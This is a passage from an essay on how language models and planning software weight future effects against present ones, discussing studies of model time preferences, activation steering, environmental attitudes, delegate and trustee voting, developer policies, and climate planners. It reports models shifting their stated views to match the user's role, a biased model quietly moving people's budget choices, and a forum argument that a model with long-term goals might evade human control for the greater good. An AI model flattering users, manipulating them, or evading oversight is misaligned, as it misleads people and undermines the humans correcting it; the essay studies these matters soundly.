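| None stated | 96% | 99% | 94% | 88% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that the researchers studied most closely, chose a payment that would miss the deadline 47% to 53% of the time. The rate was close to 50% because, at these horizons, the model almost always chose whichever option came first in the question, and each option came first half the time. Raising the later payment from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference.

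Seven of the 30 models got 95% to 100% of these questions right: three Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. Most of the small models that anyone can download scored below 50%.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models passed by following a crude rule of choosing the earlier payment whenever the horizon is under ten years. With payments after six months and ten years, that rule gives the right answer for every horizon between those dates, so the results would look the same if the models had worked out which payment arrives in time. Changing the ten-year payment to a seven-year one would help separate these explanations, because a model with a fixed ten-year rule would then wrongly choose the earlier payment at a horizon of eight years.

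Success on this test is also weak evidence of how patient a model is, because models that discount at 1% and 50% a year should both reject a payment that comes too late to count. The questions without a horizon are only slightly more informative. The $20,000 and the $100,000 are worth the same at a yearly discount rate of about 18.5%. GPT-5.4 chose the $100,000 in 62.5% of those questions and Claude Opus 4.7 in 81%, and both always chose the $300,000, which is worth waiting for at any rate below about 33%. These answers don't show whether either model would use 1% or 5% for the wetland.

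Some models that handled deadlines well had no stable preference when no deadline was given. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 94% of the time when that option was listed second and 17% when it was listed first. A test that used only one order could have made the model look very patient or very impatient.

### Changing the preference inside the model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to find where Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 represents the choice between short and long term, and to change the choice there. The model processes text in 36 layers. After each layer, its internal state at each point in the text is a list of 2,560 numbers. They copied parts of this state from one question into another and checked whether the answer changed. Several similar methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the second half of the model.

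To change the model's preference, the researchers took 300 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer, and recorded the model's internal state for every answer. They then subtracted the average state for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones. In a technique called steering, a multiple of this difference is added to the internal state as the model runs, which should push it towards long-term answers. Subtracting it should push the model towards short-term ones.

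Steering at layer 22, at the strongest setting the researchers kept, raised the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. Pilot runs at a slightly stronger setting produced incoherent text. A simple classifier distinguished short-term from long-term answers best at layer 26, where it was right 99.2% of the time, but steering there had much less effect than steering at layers 19 to 22.

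The researchers then steered the model on 13 open-ended questions, which is closer to what an assistant normally does. One was about what a team should focus on when handling a major organisational challenge. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated each answer from −10 for extreme short-term focus to +10 for extreme long-term focus. On the team question, the unsteered answer scored 2. The answer steered towards the long term scored 6 and included more about resilience and shared purpose, while the one steered towards the short term scored −3 and included more about deadlines and immediate communication. Across the 13 questions, the average shift reached 2.7 points towards the long term and 5.7 points towards the short term.

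Those scores are weak evidence that the model gave later effects more weight. The researchers told the rating model to look for time-related words, among other things, and didn't compare its ratings with human ones. An adviser can write at length about resilience and still recommend draining the wetland. Steering strength is also harder to interpret than a planner's γ, since nobody knows what yearly discount rate a given strength corresponds to. The layers involved also carry information about whether earlier steps in a chain of reasoning contained mistakes.

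### Green attitudes and low carbon prices

In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) studied views on nature, which none of these experiments covered. They gave 31 models questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes and compared the answers with those of 2,552 people surveyed in 2024. Seven statements concerned feelings, including worry about the environment that future generations will inherit. Ten concerned beliefs, such as whether the economy needs to grow even if growth harms the environment. Each set gives a score from 0 to 10.

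Nineteen models scored higher than the average German on both scales, and four scored lower on both. The gap was modest, with 22 of the 31 models within one standard deviation of the German average, a range that includes about two-thirds of the population. A model's size and country of origin made no clear difference. Kunkel and colleagues had excluded eight other models, five for failing simple factual questions and three because their answers depended on the order of the options.

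The models' answers on carbon dioxide prices were less pro-environment. Kunkel and colleagues asked what emitting a tonne costs society and what it should cost the emitter. Most answers were between 50 and 200 euros, while the German Environment Agency's value for 2024 was 300 euros with δ at 1%. (Two of the researchers work for that agency.) Most models also put the cost to society at or above the price they gave for emitters.

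This doesn't show that the models use a δ above 1%, because the social cost of carbon also depends on several other assumptions. A model may also be repeating a number that is common in its training data. Eleven models gave answers of up to about 100 euros, close to the price of European emission permits, which averaged 73 euros at auction in 2025. That is a market price for the right to emit and doesn't measure the damage emissions cause.

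Kunkel and colleagues suspect that their price questions were badly posed or that the models misunderstood them, and they note that language models often handle large numbers poorly. When asked how much to invest in preserving ecosystems, the same model could give answers that differed by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question used billions or trillions. Answers about nitrogen and phosphorus pollution ranged from a few euros to thousands. The researchers also point out that nobody has reliable values for much of nature, so it is hard to say how wrong such answers are. Their attitude questions seem more reliable, although a model's agreement that future generations matter implies little about its other preferences.

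### What happens when users say who they are

The attitude scores also changed when the researchers added a sentence about the user. They tested three models with statements such as "I am the CFO of a large corporation", then with the same roles assigned to the model ("You are the CFO…"). The table gives the average distance each model's scores moved from their usual position, measured on the feelings and beliefs scales together.

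| Model | User states the role | Model receives the role |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.93 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.63 | 2.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 1.28 |

Shifts of nearly 2 points are large because all 31 models originally scored between about 6 and 10. A role at an organisation that campaigns for social and environmental justice raised the scores, and the role of an economically liberal politician tended to lower them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores changed more when the user stated a role than when the model was given the role, so it was responding to the person asking even without being told to imitate anyone.

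Some adjustment to the user is reasonable. If a thirty-year-old asks how to divide her own money between now and old age, a good adviser should want to know what she cares about. But the value of a wetland to the people who will live beside it in 2126 doesn't depend on whether a banker or a campaigner is asking. An assistant that gives them different figures may leave both more confident in the view they started with.

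The models were not especially good at imitating the survey's groups either. When the user described one of the survey's five types of attitude, even Grok 4.1, the most accurate of the three models, missed that group's actual position by almost 2 points on average. This is a concern for anyone who wants models to vote on users' behalf.

### Do the questionnaires predict advice?

There is some evidence that models' environmental beliefs carry over into their recommendations. Kunkel and colleagues asked each model how much the user should drive, fly, heat and eat, then calculated how much the recommended changes would reduce a person's emissions. The reductions ranged from under 1 tonne a year to about 5 tonnes, and models with greener beliefs generally recommended larger ones. There were exceptions, such as DeepSeek-Chat, which scored high on environmental beliefs but made recommendations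 that saved relatively little. All the recommendations were single numbers or choices from a list, with no room for explanation, so they resemble the rest of the questionnaire more than a conversation.

A model's choices in a role can be a poor guide to the advice it gives someone in that position. Ross and colleagues had GPT-4 make gambling choices while acting as a teenager, a middle-aged person or an older person, then asked it to advise people of the same ages. Its attitudes to risk and loss changed in different ways in the two cases. When giving advice, for instance, it suggested that older people should be less averse to losses than the other two groups. The experiment didn't cover delayed rewards.

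A model's explanation can also contradict its choice. In one of the heroin-user tests, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today, explained why, and then gave "later" as its final answer. Scoring only the final answer would count this as patience, but a user reading the whole reply would probably take it as advice to accept the money now.

Tests can resemble real advice more closely and still allow controlled comparisons. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of questions that differed only in the feature meant to trigger a bias, and placed them in 200 management scenarios. The model first reasoned freely about the options, and a second prompt extracted its choice. The same design could vary the delay of a benefit across questions about pensions, medical treatment and fisheries. It would show whether a model that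 chooses to wait for $100 also recommends a diet whose benefits come in old age, or a harvest that leaves enough fish for the next generation.

The open-ended evidence on time so far consists mainly of the 13 steered prompts, all answered by one small model. Developers have since released successors to the newest models in these studies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. These successors may answer differently, since there were large differences between models and even between two versions of Qwen3-4B.

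## Who may choose the weight?

Perhaps nobody chose the weight that a language model gives to later effects, but the user, the company that built the model, a public authority or the model itself could choose it. How strong a claim each has depends largely on who will bear the later harms.

### Costs to oneself and costs to others

Suppose a farmer owns a corner of the wetland and asks a chat assistant whether to drain it. Draining it would earn him 50,000 a year for 20 years and cost his neighbours 30,000 a year in flood damage forever. He tells the assistant that he discounts money at 5% a year.

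At 5%, the farmer's gain is worth 623,000 and his neighbours' loss 600,000, so an assistant that counts everyone but uses his rate will recommend draining. At 3%, the gain is worth 744,000 and the loss 1 million. The farmer can be as impatient as he likes with his own money, but his 5% doesn't measure how much his neighbours would mind a flood in thirty years, and he can't consent to the flood for them.

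The assistant could discount his gain at 5% and their loss at 3%, which gives 623,000 against 1 million. That respects his preference about his own income, although mixing rates can make the advice change as time passes.

### The user

If the later costs fall only on the user, she has the strongest claim to choose the weight. She usually knows more about her health, savings and plans than a company does, and she has to live with the result. People can also reasonably disagree about how much of a life to spend preparing for the rest of it. A system that overrides her choice for her own good is paternalistic, and it may be wrong about what is good for her.

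But her choices can conflict. Because of present bias, a viewer may decide in the afternoon not to watch another episode and then watch it at midnight. If she asks the feed in the afternoon to stop at eleven, it follows her instructions by stopping, which is much less paternalistic than imposing a bedtime on everyone. But if her employer then cancels the morning's meeting, staying up might do her no harm, and the feed would be stopping her without any benefit to her.

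One compromise is to let her tighten the limit immediately but loosen it only from the following night. Since she tends to decline the episode when she chooses a day ahead, she would usually keep the limit. She would still miss the occasional harmless late night, so the delay works best for people who often regret staying up.

Derek Parfit raised a more radical doubt about leaving such choices to the user. He suggested that a person's self in forty years may be so weakly connected to her present self that neglecting it resembles neglecting somebody else. If so, harming oneself and harming others differ only in degree. The thirty-year-old would then have a stronger reason to save for old age, but a feed still wouldn't have the authority to make her do it.

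### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish delegates, who do what people say they want, from trustees, who do what they judge to be in people's interest. Edmund Burke defended trusteeship in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative betrays them if he sacrifices his judgement to their opinion. An assistant that flatters its users is a bad trustee, and it is also a bad delegate if they want accurate answers as well as flattery.

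Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had four language models act as both delegates and trustees on questions of American policy. GPT-4o invented 100 voters, each with a biography. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they scored from 0 to 100 how well a "yes" and a "no" would serve that person in each of six five-year periods. The researchers then discounted the scores, added them up and cast the vote for the answer with the higher total.

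For example, suppose a carbon tax scores 40 in the first period, 50 in the second and 60 in each of the last four, while rejecting it scores 60 in the first, 55 in the second and 50 in each of the last four. Without discounting, the totals are 330 and 315, so the trustee votes for the tax. It votes against the tax if the discount factor is below about 0.86 per period, or a discount rate of roughly 3% a year. In a simpler version of the experiment, the models gave each option one short-term and one long-term score, and the researchers varied the weight on each.

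They also recorded each model's default, meaning how it voted when they described no voter and asked what would benefit society. The table shows how often votes matched that default on contested issues, such as immigration and the minimum wage.

| Model | Delegate | Trustee favouring the long term |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |

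Average support for more immigration, which the models favoured by default, rose from 59% to 92%. Republicans' agreement with the models' defaults rose from 19% to 62%, while Democrats' fell from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% among people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000. A trustee of this kind would therefore overrule some groups much more often than others.

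The researchers also chose five subjects on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. Giving the long term more weight moved votes towards the experts' views in three of the four models. GPT-4o mini moved slightly away, mainly because its answers on modified food and tariffs depended on the wording. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

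Fulay and colleagues count this as a possible benefit of trusteeship. But every model's default already matched the experts on all of these subjects, so a trustee would have moved towards the experts whether it reasoned well about voters' interests or ignored the voters and repeated its default. To tell which happened, researchers would need subjects on which experts agree and the model's default is wrong. Agreement fell among Democrats, which is a small sign that the models did more than repeat their defaults, since repetition would have raised agreement in every group.

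The change from delegate to trustee also has the model estimate voters' interests instead of predicting their votes, as well as give later years more weight. Some of GPT-4o's rise from 63% to 83% may come from the first difference. Because the voters are invented, nobody can check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or the trustees served them well.

Even the trustee takes a fairly short view, because the scores stop after 30 years and cover only the voter's own interests. Over 30 years without discounting, draining the wetland yields 100 million and keeping it yields 60 million, so this trustee would drain it.

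### The system's own judgement

A capable model might predict long-term effects better than its user, its developer or a town council, and it has no financial stake in the decision. If its forecasts were reliably better, ignoring them would harm people. But an accurate forecast of floods in 2070 doesn't settle how much those floods should count. The weight a model gives them comes from its training, so letting the model choose partly means letting its developer choose without having to disclose the choice.

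Models also disagree with each other about public priorities. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. On average, the models gave about 15% to pensions and older people, whereas European governments give them 40% to 45% of social spending. This is partly because the models also had to fund education, courts and the environment, which the European figures mostly leave out. Real budgets aren't necessarily right, either. It is harder to explain why, for Spain, Claude gave pensions and older people 25.6% and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%, a difference of about $69 billion a year.

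Giving a person the final say may not be enough to correct such a bias. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a public budget before and after talking to a politically biased model. Their budgets moved towards the model's bias, largely without their noticing.

Another argument against giving a model long-term aims of its own is safety. A commenter on the forum post *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people prefer models that simply follow instructions, because a model with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it should evade human control for the greater good. This argument offers no evidence that this has happened, but it applies even if the model's goals are good.

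### The developer

A model has to answer before a user has expressed any preference, so its developer can't avoid setting a default. The developer can also see patterns across many conversations that no single user could. But it may earn money from use that people regret, and one mistake reaches every user at once, as with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. This includes giving "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user" as well as their immediate interests. Anthropic says it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, and that it wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a friend who does them good.

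Under Anthropic's policy on dependence, it is acceptable for users to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude can just supply it. But if she has said she wants to become a better programmer, doing all her work for her could be a disservice. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

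Anthropic also warns against paternalism and moralising. If a user decides to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude may express concern but should respect the decision. When other people would bear the harm, the company compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. The constitution therefore treats the viewer's late night differently from the farmer's drainage. But it doesn't quantify "appropriate weight", so two careful readers could still give the farmer opposite advice.

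OpenAI relies more on instructions. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, establishes a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come before a developer's instructions, and a developer's come before a user's. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues that if it trained them to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

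OpenAI still doesn't want its models to do whatever users ask. It says it aims to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. It also wants models to avoid sycophancy, and in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec it told them to push back politely when a request goes against the user's best interests.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply gives the plan, while the reply that breaks the rules first asks the user to justify the business ethically. Most of the harm from tobacco comes decades later and falls on customers, not on the person asking. OpenAI's approach leaves that harm largely to the law, which is reasonable where the law deals with it well. It offers less protection against harms that legislators have overlooked, such as the loss of a fish species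 that nobody has listed as endangered.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those figures cover the whole document, so they don't measure how often either model put a user's long-term interests first.

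In planning systems, developers also have influence that no policy document describes. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* that whoever writes the reward function can favour one group's interests over another's. Whoever defines the states and actions also shapes what people regard as possible. For example, a fishery planning system that can only set a yearly quota will never propose closing the spawning grounds for a month. If it observes only the size of the stock, it can't respond to a decline in the seabirds that eat the fish.

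The town could lose control of its decision in the same way. When it expected to learn more about floods, its best option was to wait ten years before deciding. If the software's builders had offered only "drain" and "keep", the councillors would have voted on the wetland without seeing the option to wait.

Chapman and colleagues conclude that elected officials can lose the power to define a problem even while they keep the final say. They support this with examples rather than measurements, and most of the planning programs they discuss were still proposals in 2022. Chapman and colleagues accept that consultants who build ordinary models have similar influence, but think the problem is worse with learned policies because it is harder to find out why a program recommends what it does. That would also make it harder to hold anyone responsible if a fish stock collapsed after officials followed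 a program's quotas.

### A public authority

When the later costs fall on other people, as with the wetland, a public authority has a better claim to choose the weight than the user or the developer. Some of the people who would suffer the floods can vote the authority out, and it can make rules that bind everyone.

*Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* (Hauser, 2025) reports that people are often willing to give something up for later generations, but that a minority who refuse can undermine the rest. Binding rules matter because they can stop that minority. In an experiment that Hauser and colleagues published in 2014, groups took money from a shared pool, which refilled for the next group only if they left enough in it. When each person took what they liked, a few people usually took so much that the pool did not refill.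 When the group voted and everyone had to take the median of the votes, the pool usually refilled.

A vote on the weight protects future people, who cannot vote, only if most voters want to protect them. Governments can also change policy quickly, as the United States did with its discount rates for regulations. And an authority that set the weight for private decisions, such as when to stop watching television, would be paternalistic on a larger scale than any feed. The case for such an authority is strongest where one person's choice harms another.

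### People who cannot speak yet

People who will be born in 2100 have expressed no preferences for a delegate to follow, so anyone who represents them has to act as a trustee. They can't correct a trustee who misjudges their interests, and they have nothing to bargain with. As Hauser points out, people often cooperate because they expect something in return, but distant generations can't repay anyone who has died.

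Wales has tried to give future generations a representative by law. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what a public body does and make recommendations but can't overturn its decisions. The Act also requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and to set objectives that serve seven national goals, but it doesn't set a discount rate.

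The Act's best-known test also involved a wetland. In 2019 the Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected a new stretch of the M4 motorway across the Gwent Levels, although the inspector at the public inquiry had recommended building it. The commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed the road. Drakeford's reasons included the cost, which was well over £1 billion, and the environmental damage, so he might have rejected it without the Act. The case therefore isn't good evidence of how much difference the Act made.

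The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues in Japan have tried a different method, called future design, in which living people speak for a later generation. In the town of Yahaba, some groups of residents discussed local policy as themselves, while others imagined they were living there in 2060. The groups speaking for 2060 were more willing to take on slow and difficult projects. In a related laboratory experiment, groups of three chose between more money for themselves and more for later groups. Asking one member to speak for the later groups roughly doubled the share of groups that chose the more generous option.

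This is better evidence of an effect than the motorway decision, because the researchers could compare groups with and without a representative of the future. But the money at stake in a laboratory is small, and the people of 2060 can't say whether anyone represented them well. Still, a town could cheaply ask a few councillors to argue for the residents of 2060 before the council sets its planner's discount rate.

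People also influence later generations when their behaviour trains an algorithm, often without thinking about it. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, by von Schenk, Villeval and Klockmann, reports an online experiment in which participants played dictator games, where one person decides how to divide money with another. Their choices trained an algorithm that would make decisions affecting later participants. Knowing this made people behave less selfishly, but only if the algorithm's later decisions might also harm them themselves.

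If the same is true outside the laboratory, telling users that their clicks will shape what later users see won't make them much more considerate unless the results could also affect them. A platform can make users share the effects of their clicks over the next few years by training everyone's feed, including theirs, on the same data. But nothing like this could make the town's present residents share the risk of a flood in 2126.

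## How to write the weight down

No matter who chooses the weight on later effects, other people can question it only if they can see it. A discount rate alone isn't enough, because two advisers could both declare 3% and still disagree about the wetland if one assumes its yearly value rises with incomes and the other assumes it stays constant.

### What a complete statement contains

Freeman and Groom nearly provide a model. They publish each part of their rate with a plausible range, include the scarcity of nature in the yearly values, and want analysts to treat irreplaceable things separately. This table adapts their approach to the town's adviser as an illustration, not an existing standard.

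| Item | Entry for the wetland adviser |
|---|---|
| Whose welfare counts | Present and future residents of the town. Nobody downstream, and no animals for their own sake |
| Effects and unit | Crop income, flood protection and fish, in today's money |
| Horizon | No cut-off. An intact wetland keeps providing its services forever |
| δ | 0.5% (plausible values: 0 or 0.5%) |
| η | 1.25 (1 to 1.5) |
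| Growth in consumption | 1.5% a year (1% to 1.75%) |
| Other adjustments | −0.5 points for rare disasters (−1 to 0), +1 point for ordinary project risk, then rounding |
| Resulting discount rate | 3% in every year |
| Natural goods | Services worth 2 million in year 1, rising by 1.5% a year |
| Limits | No draining if it would wipe out a species found nowhere else |
| Result | Keep the wetland, by 133.3 million to 74.4 million |

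Leaving out a row can mislead readers. δ, η and growth alone give a discount rate of 2.4%. If the wetland's yearly value were constant, the town would keep the wetland at a discount rate of 2.4% but drain it at 3%, so a reader who saw only δ, η and growth would expect the wrong recommendation.

The ranges help show which row matters most. The discount rate is 1% if every part of it is set to its lowest plausible value and 4.1% if every part is set to its highest. If the wetland's yearly value stays constant, the break-even rate is 2.6%, which falls inside that range, so two economists with defensible numbers could give opposite advice. If the value rises by 1.5% a year, the break-even rate is 4.6%, and the town should keep the wetland at any rate in the range. A councillor who wants to challenge the adviser should therefore ask about the 1.5% before the discount rate.

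The horizon also matters more because the yearly value rises. A 125-year cut-off would remove 21 million from the value of keeping the wetland, compared with under 2 million if the yearly value stayed constant.

Anyone writing down a weight also has to specify whether it adjusts the yearly values or the discount rate. Freeman and Groom show that the rate cut equivalent to a given increase in a benefit depends on how far away the benefit is. Doubling a benefit has the same effect as cutting the rate by about 7 percentage points if the benefit arrives in ten years, and by 0.7 points if it arrives in a hundred.

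The row about whose welfare counts may cause the most argument. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, notes that people can disagree about whether to include past generations, future generations and other forms of life in the calculation. The wetland entry lists whose welfare it leaves out, because a councillor can spot a doubtful number more easily than the omission of a fishery.

### Sums, limits and sets of options

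The statement also has to include how the planner combines present and later effects. Suppose the town could drain half the wetland, gaining half the crops and keeping half the services. It would need a dyke between the two halves, either a short one for 5 million or a longer one for 15 million. For simplicity, the example leaves out discounting and rising values.

| Option | Total over 20 years (millions) | Yearly services left afterwards (millions) |
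|---|---|---|
| Drain everything | 100 | 0 |
| Drain half, short dyke | 65 | 1 |
| Drain half, long dyke | 55 | 1 |
| Keep everything | 40 | 2 |

A weighted sum multiplies the last column by a weight, w, and adds it to the 20-year total. The planner drains everything if w is below 30 and keeps everything if it is above 30. Draining half would beat draining everything only if w were above 35, and would beat keeping everything only if w were below 25, so the planner never chooses it. The council gets a clear answer without having to do anything, but councillors who would have liked the compromise may never learn that it exists.

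Setting a limit can lead to the compromise. If the town must leave services worth at least 1 million a year, the best option is to drain half with the short dyke. But someone has to know the right limit, and the recommendation alone doesn't show what the limit costs. Raising the limit from 1 million to 1.1 million would force the town to keep everything and give up 25 million over the 20 years.

Limits can also make a narrow miss look like a disaster. *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) uses a simple model of the world with a ceiling of 345 billion tonnes of excess carbon in the atmosphere and a floor of $40 trillion for yearly output. If nobody acts, the model drifts towards $48 trillion of output and 350 billion tonnes of carbon, only 1.4% over the ceiling. Judging that future by the ceiling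 is sensible if something abrupt happens near 345 billion tonnes, but much less so if the harm rises smoothly.

Economists disagree in a similar way about fairness. Manski quotes a textbook by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz that distinguishes between balancing fairness against welfare and treating it as a restriction on which policies a government may use.

The planner could instead show the council every efficient option, leaving out any option that another matches on both columns and beats on at least one. This removes only the long dyke. Of these methods, this one shows the trade-off most openly, although the planner's builders still chose the columns and the options. It also leaves the hardest part, choosing among the options, to the council. If councillors keep everything rather than drain half, they give up 25 million for an extra 1 million a year from year 21, which implies a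 w of at least 25 even if nobody mentions a weight.

### A climate planner that offers 22 policies

Governments that can't agree on how to value a degree of warming might find a set of options more useful than a single answer. In *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025) built a planner called JUSTICE that produces such a set. It models the economy with RICE50+, a regional descendant of Nordhaus's DICE model, and temperatures with FAIR, a simplified climate model. Output causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming destroys part of each region's output. Twelve agents, each representing a world region, decide every year from 2015 to 2300 what share of emissions to cut and how much output to reinvest.

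All the agents receive the same two rewards. One is total world output minus climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions. The other is 1 divided by the temperature rise since pre-industrial times, so it grows as warming falls.

To find the trade-offs, the researchers drew 100 pairs of weights. For each pair, they trained the agents to maximise the weighted sum of the two rewards, and they kept the resulting policy only if no other policy beat it the way the short dyke beats the long one. They repeated the training with ten random starting points and got 22 policies. Because the method uses weighted sums, it can miss compromises like draining half the wetland. Biswas and colleagues list the linear weighting as a limitation.

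They compare three of the policies with the single plan that RICE50+ produces. The policy that favours the climate starts with the lowest output but eventually matches RICE50+. A compromise policy gives up slightly more output than RICE50+ in the near term but later produces hundreds of trillions of dollars more, with warming of about 3.5°C by 2300. Overall, the compromise does slightly better than RICE50+ on both objectives, but this is weak evidence because the two plans rely on different climate models.

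The compromise also had, on average, the most equal emissions across regions of the four plans, as measured by the Gini index, which runs from 0 for full equality to 1 for maximum inequality. Under RICE50+ the index rose to about 0.5 by 2100. Biswas and colleagues suggest that the climate policy may make developing countries limit emissions they need for growth, while the policy that favours output probably lets rich countries emit more.

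No agent received a reward for fairness, so the greater equality is a by-product. The index gives each region the same weight regardless of population. It measures who emits, not who suffers the damage or pays to prevent it. It also compares regions within the same year, so it doesn't measure fairness between generations.

### Why the planner still has to discount

With the 22 policies, governments don't have to agree on a price for a degree of warming, but they still need to discount. Each policy's output score combines output in 2030 with output in 2290, so someone has to decide how much each year counts. Biswas and colleagues include γ in their formula but don't state its value. If it were 0.99, output in 2300 would have about 6% of the weight of output in 2015. The calculation also stops in 2300, so it leaves out any later warming.

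The temperature reward contains another weight on time. Warming from 1°C to 1.5°C lowers the reward by 0.33, but warming from 3°C to 3.5°C lowers it by only 0.05. So if the world keeps getting warmer, avoiding half a degree early counts for much more than avoiding half a degree late, even when γ is 1. Economists usually assume the opposite, that each extra degree does more harm than the last.

The output reward favours later years because an extra dollar counts equally in a poor region in 2030 and a much richer one in 2290, which amounts to setting η to zero. Output also includes what regions reinvest, so a policy could score well while leaving people little to live on.

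Publishing results year by year makes these choices easier to question. Biswas and colleagues do this for the three policies they highlight, so a government could apply its own discount rate to those figures. However, it could only rank the policies that training had produced, and training with a different γ might have produced others.

Nobody could now follow these policies exactly, because they start cutting emissions in 2015. Biswas and colleagues leave studies involving climate negotiators to future work, so it isn't yet clear whether the 22 options would help negotiators agree.

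### Reporting the break-even point

A planner that recommends a single option can still show how much the recommendation depends on the discount rate. "Drain only if you discount at more than 2.6%" gives the council more information than "drain", because a councillor who favours 1% and one who favours 4% can each see what their own rate implies.

Official guidance already uses this idea. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) defines a switching value as the value a variable would have to reach for an option to stop being value for money. In its example, a five-year project has an initial investment of £2 million and would break even if that rose to £2,582,000. The break-even discount rate is usually called the internal rate of return. ATAP's *Discount benefits and costs, calculate summary results*, part of Australia's transport guidelines, notes that central agencies sometimes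 require this rate.

Software that uses the internal rate of return needs more than the usual rule, which is to accept a project if its return is higher than the discount rate. That rule works when the costs come first. Draining the wetland brings the gains first, so the software should accept it only if its return is lower than the discount rate. Some projects have two internal rates of return. A quarry that costs 100 to open, earns 230 a year later and costs 132 to clean up the year after that is worthwhile only at discount rates between 10% and 20%.

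A more common problem is that a break-even figure holds everything else fixed. In the same example, HM Treasury also considers equipment costs that turn out 40% higher, which would still leave the project £432,000 ahead. The project would be acceptable with either an investment of £2.5 million or the higher equipment costs, but it would lose money with both.

The wetland's 2.6% has this weakness because it assumes a constant yearly value. A two-way table is a simple fix. This one shows, in millions, how much more keeping the wetland is worth than draining it, with negative numbers where draining is better.

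| Discount rate | Value constant | Rises 0.5% a year | Rises 1% a year | Rises 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 52 | 118 | 318 |
| 3% | −8 | 6 | 26 | 59 |
| 4% | −18 | −11 | −1 | 12 |
| 5% | −22 | −18 | −12 | −5 |
| Break-even rate | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.6% |

A councillor who discounts at 4% can see from the table that keeping the wetland is better only if its value will rise by more than about 1% a year. The table still assumes that the crop forecast and the initial 2 million are right. If more than two numbers are in doubt, the planner should vary the two that affect the result most and list the others as fixed.

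Freeman and Groom oppose testing different discount rates like this. They argue that a present value is already a single average over uncertain futures, so putting a range around it makes no sense. They add that analysts have no rule for choosing between results at different rates, and that departments might choose differently. They accept that averaging can't resolve a disagreement about values, but they want HM Treasury to resolve it by choosing the best single rate it can.

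That arrangement suits a government that compares thousands of projects, partly because it stops a department from picking whichever rate favours its plan. The town's adviser has no authority to impose a rate on the councillors. It could make one recommendation using the rate the council has declared and give the break-even rate beside it. The break-even rate depends only on the two options, so it stays the same whichever rate the council prefers.

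### Break-even points in a conversation

Freeman and Groom's principle of proportionality, that the effort put into an appraisal should match its scale and risk, is also useful for chat assistants. An assistant doesn't need to state the weight when someone asks what to watch tonight. Someone who asks about her pension may need a sentence or two about it, but probably doesn't want a table of parameters.

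Suppose she is 60 and can take either £100,000 now or £6,000 a year for life, rising with inflation. The assistant could tell her that if her savings would earn 3% a year above inflation, the yearly payments are worth more provided she lives to 84. If they would only keep up with inflation, she needs to live to 77. This gives her the main result of a two-way table in terms of her own age and savings. The assistant could then ask whether she needs the money soon, and give its other assumptions if she wants them.

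The same approach works when other people bear the cost. The farmer who asked about draining his corner of the wetland would earn a million over 20 years, while his neighbours would lose 30,000 a year forever. An assistant could tell him that by year 34 they will have lost more than he gained. If he asks about discounting, it could add that his gains outweigh their losses only at discount rates above about 4.7%, which is only slightly below the 5% he uses.

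No published trial seems to have tested advice in this form. One risk is that the assistant can steer people while appearing open, because it chooses which assumption to mention. If it told the farmer only about the 4.7%, for example, he might not notice that the calculation lets his gains cancel out his neighbours' losses without any payment to them.

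## How to audit the weight

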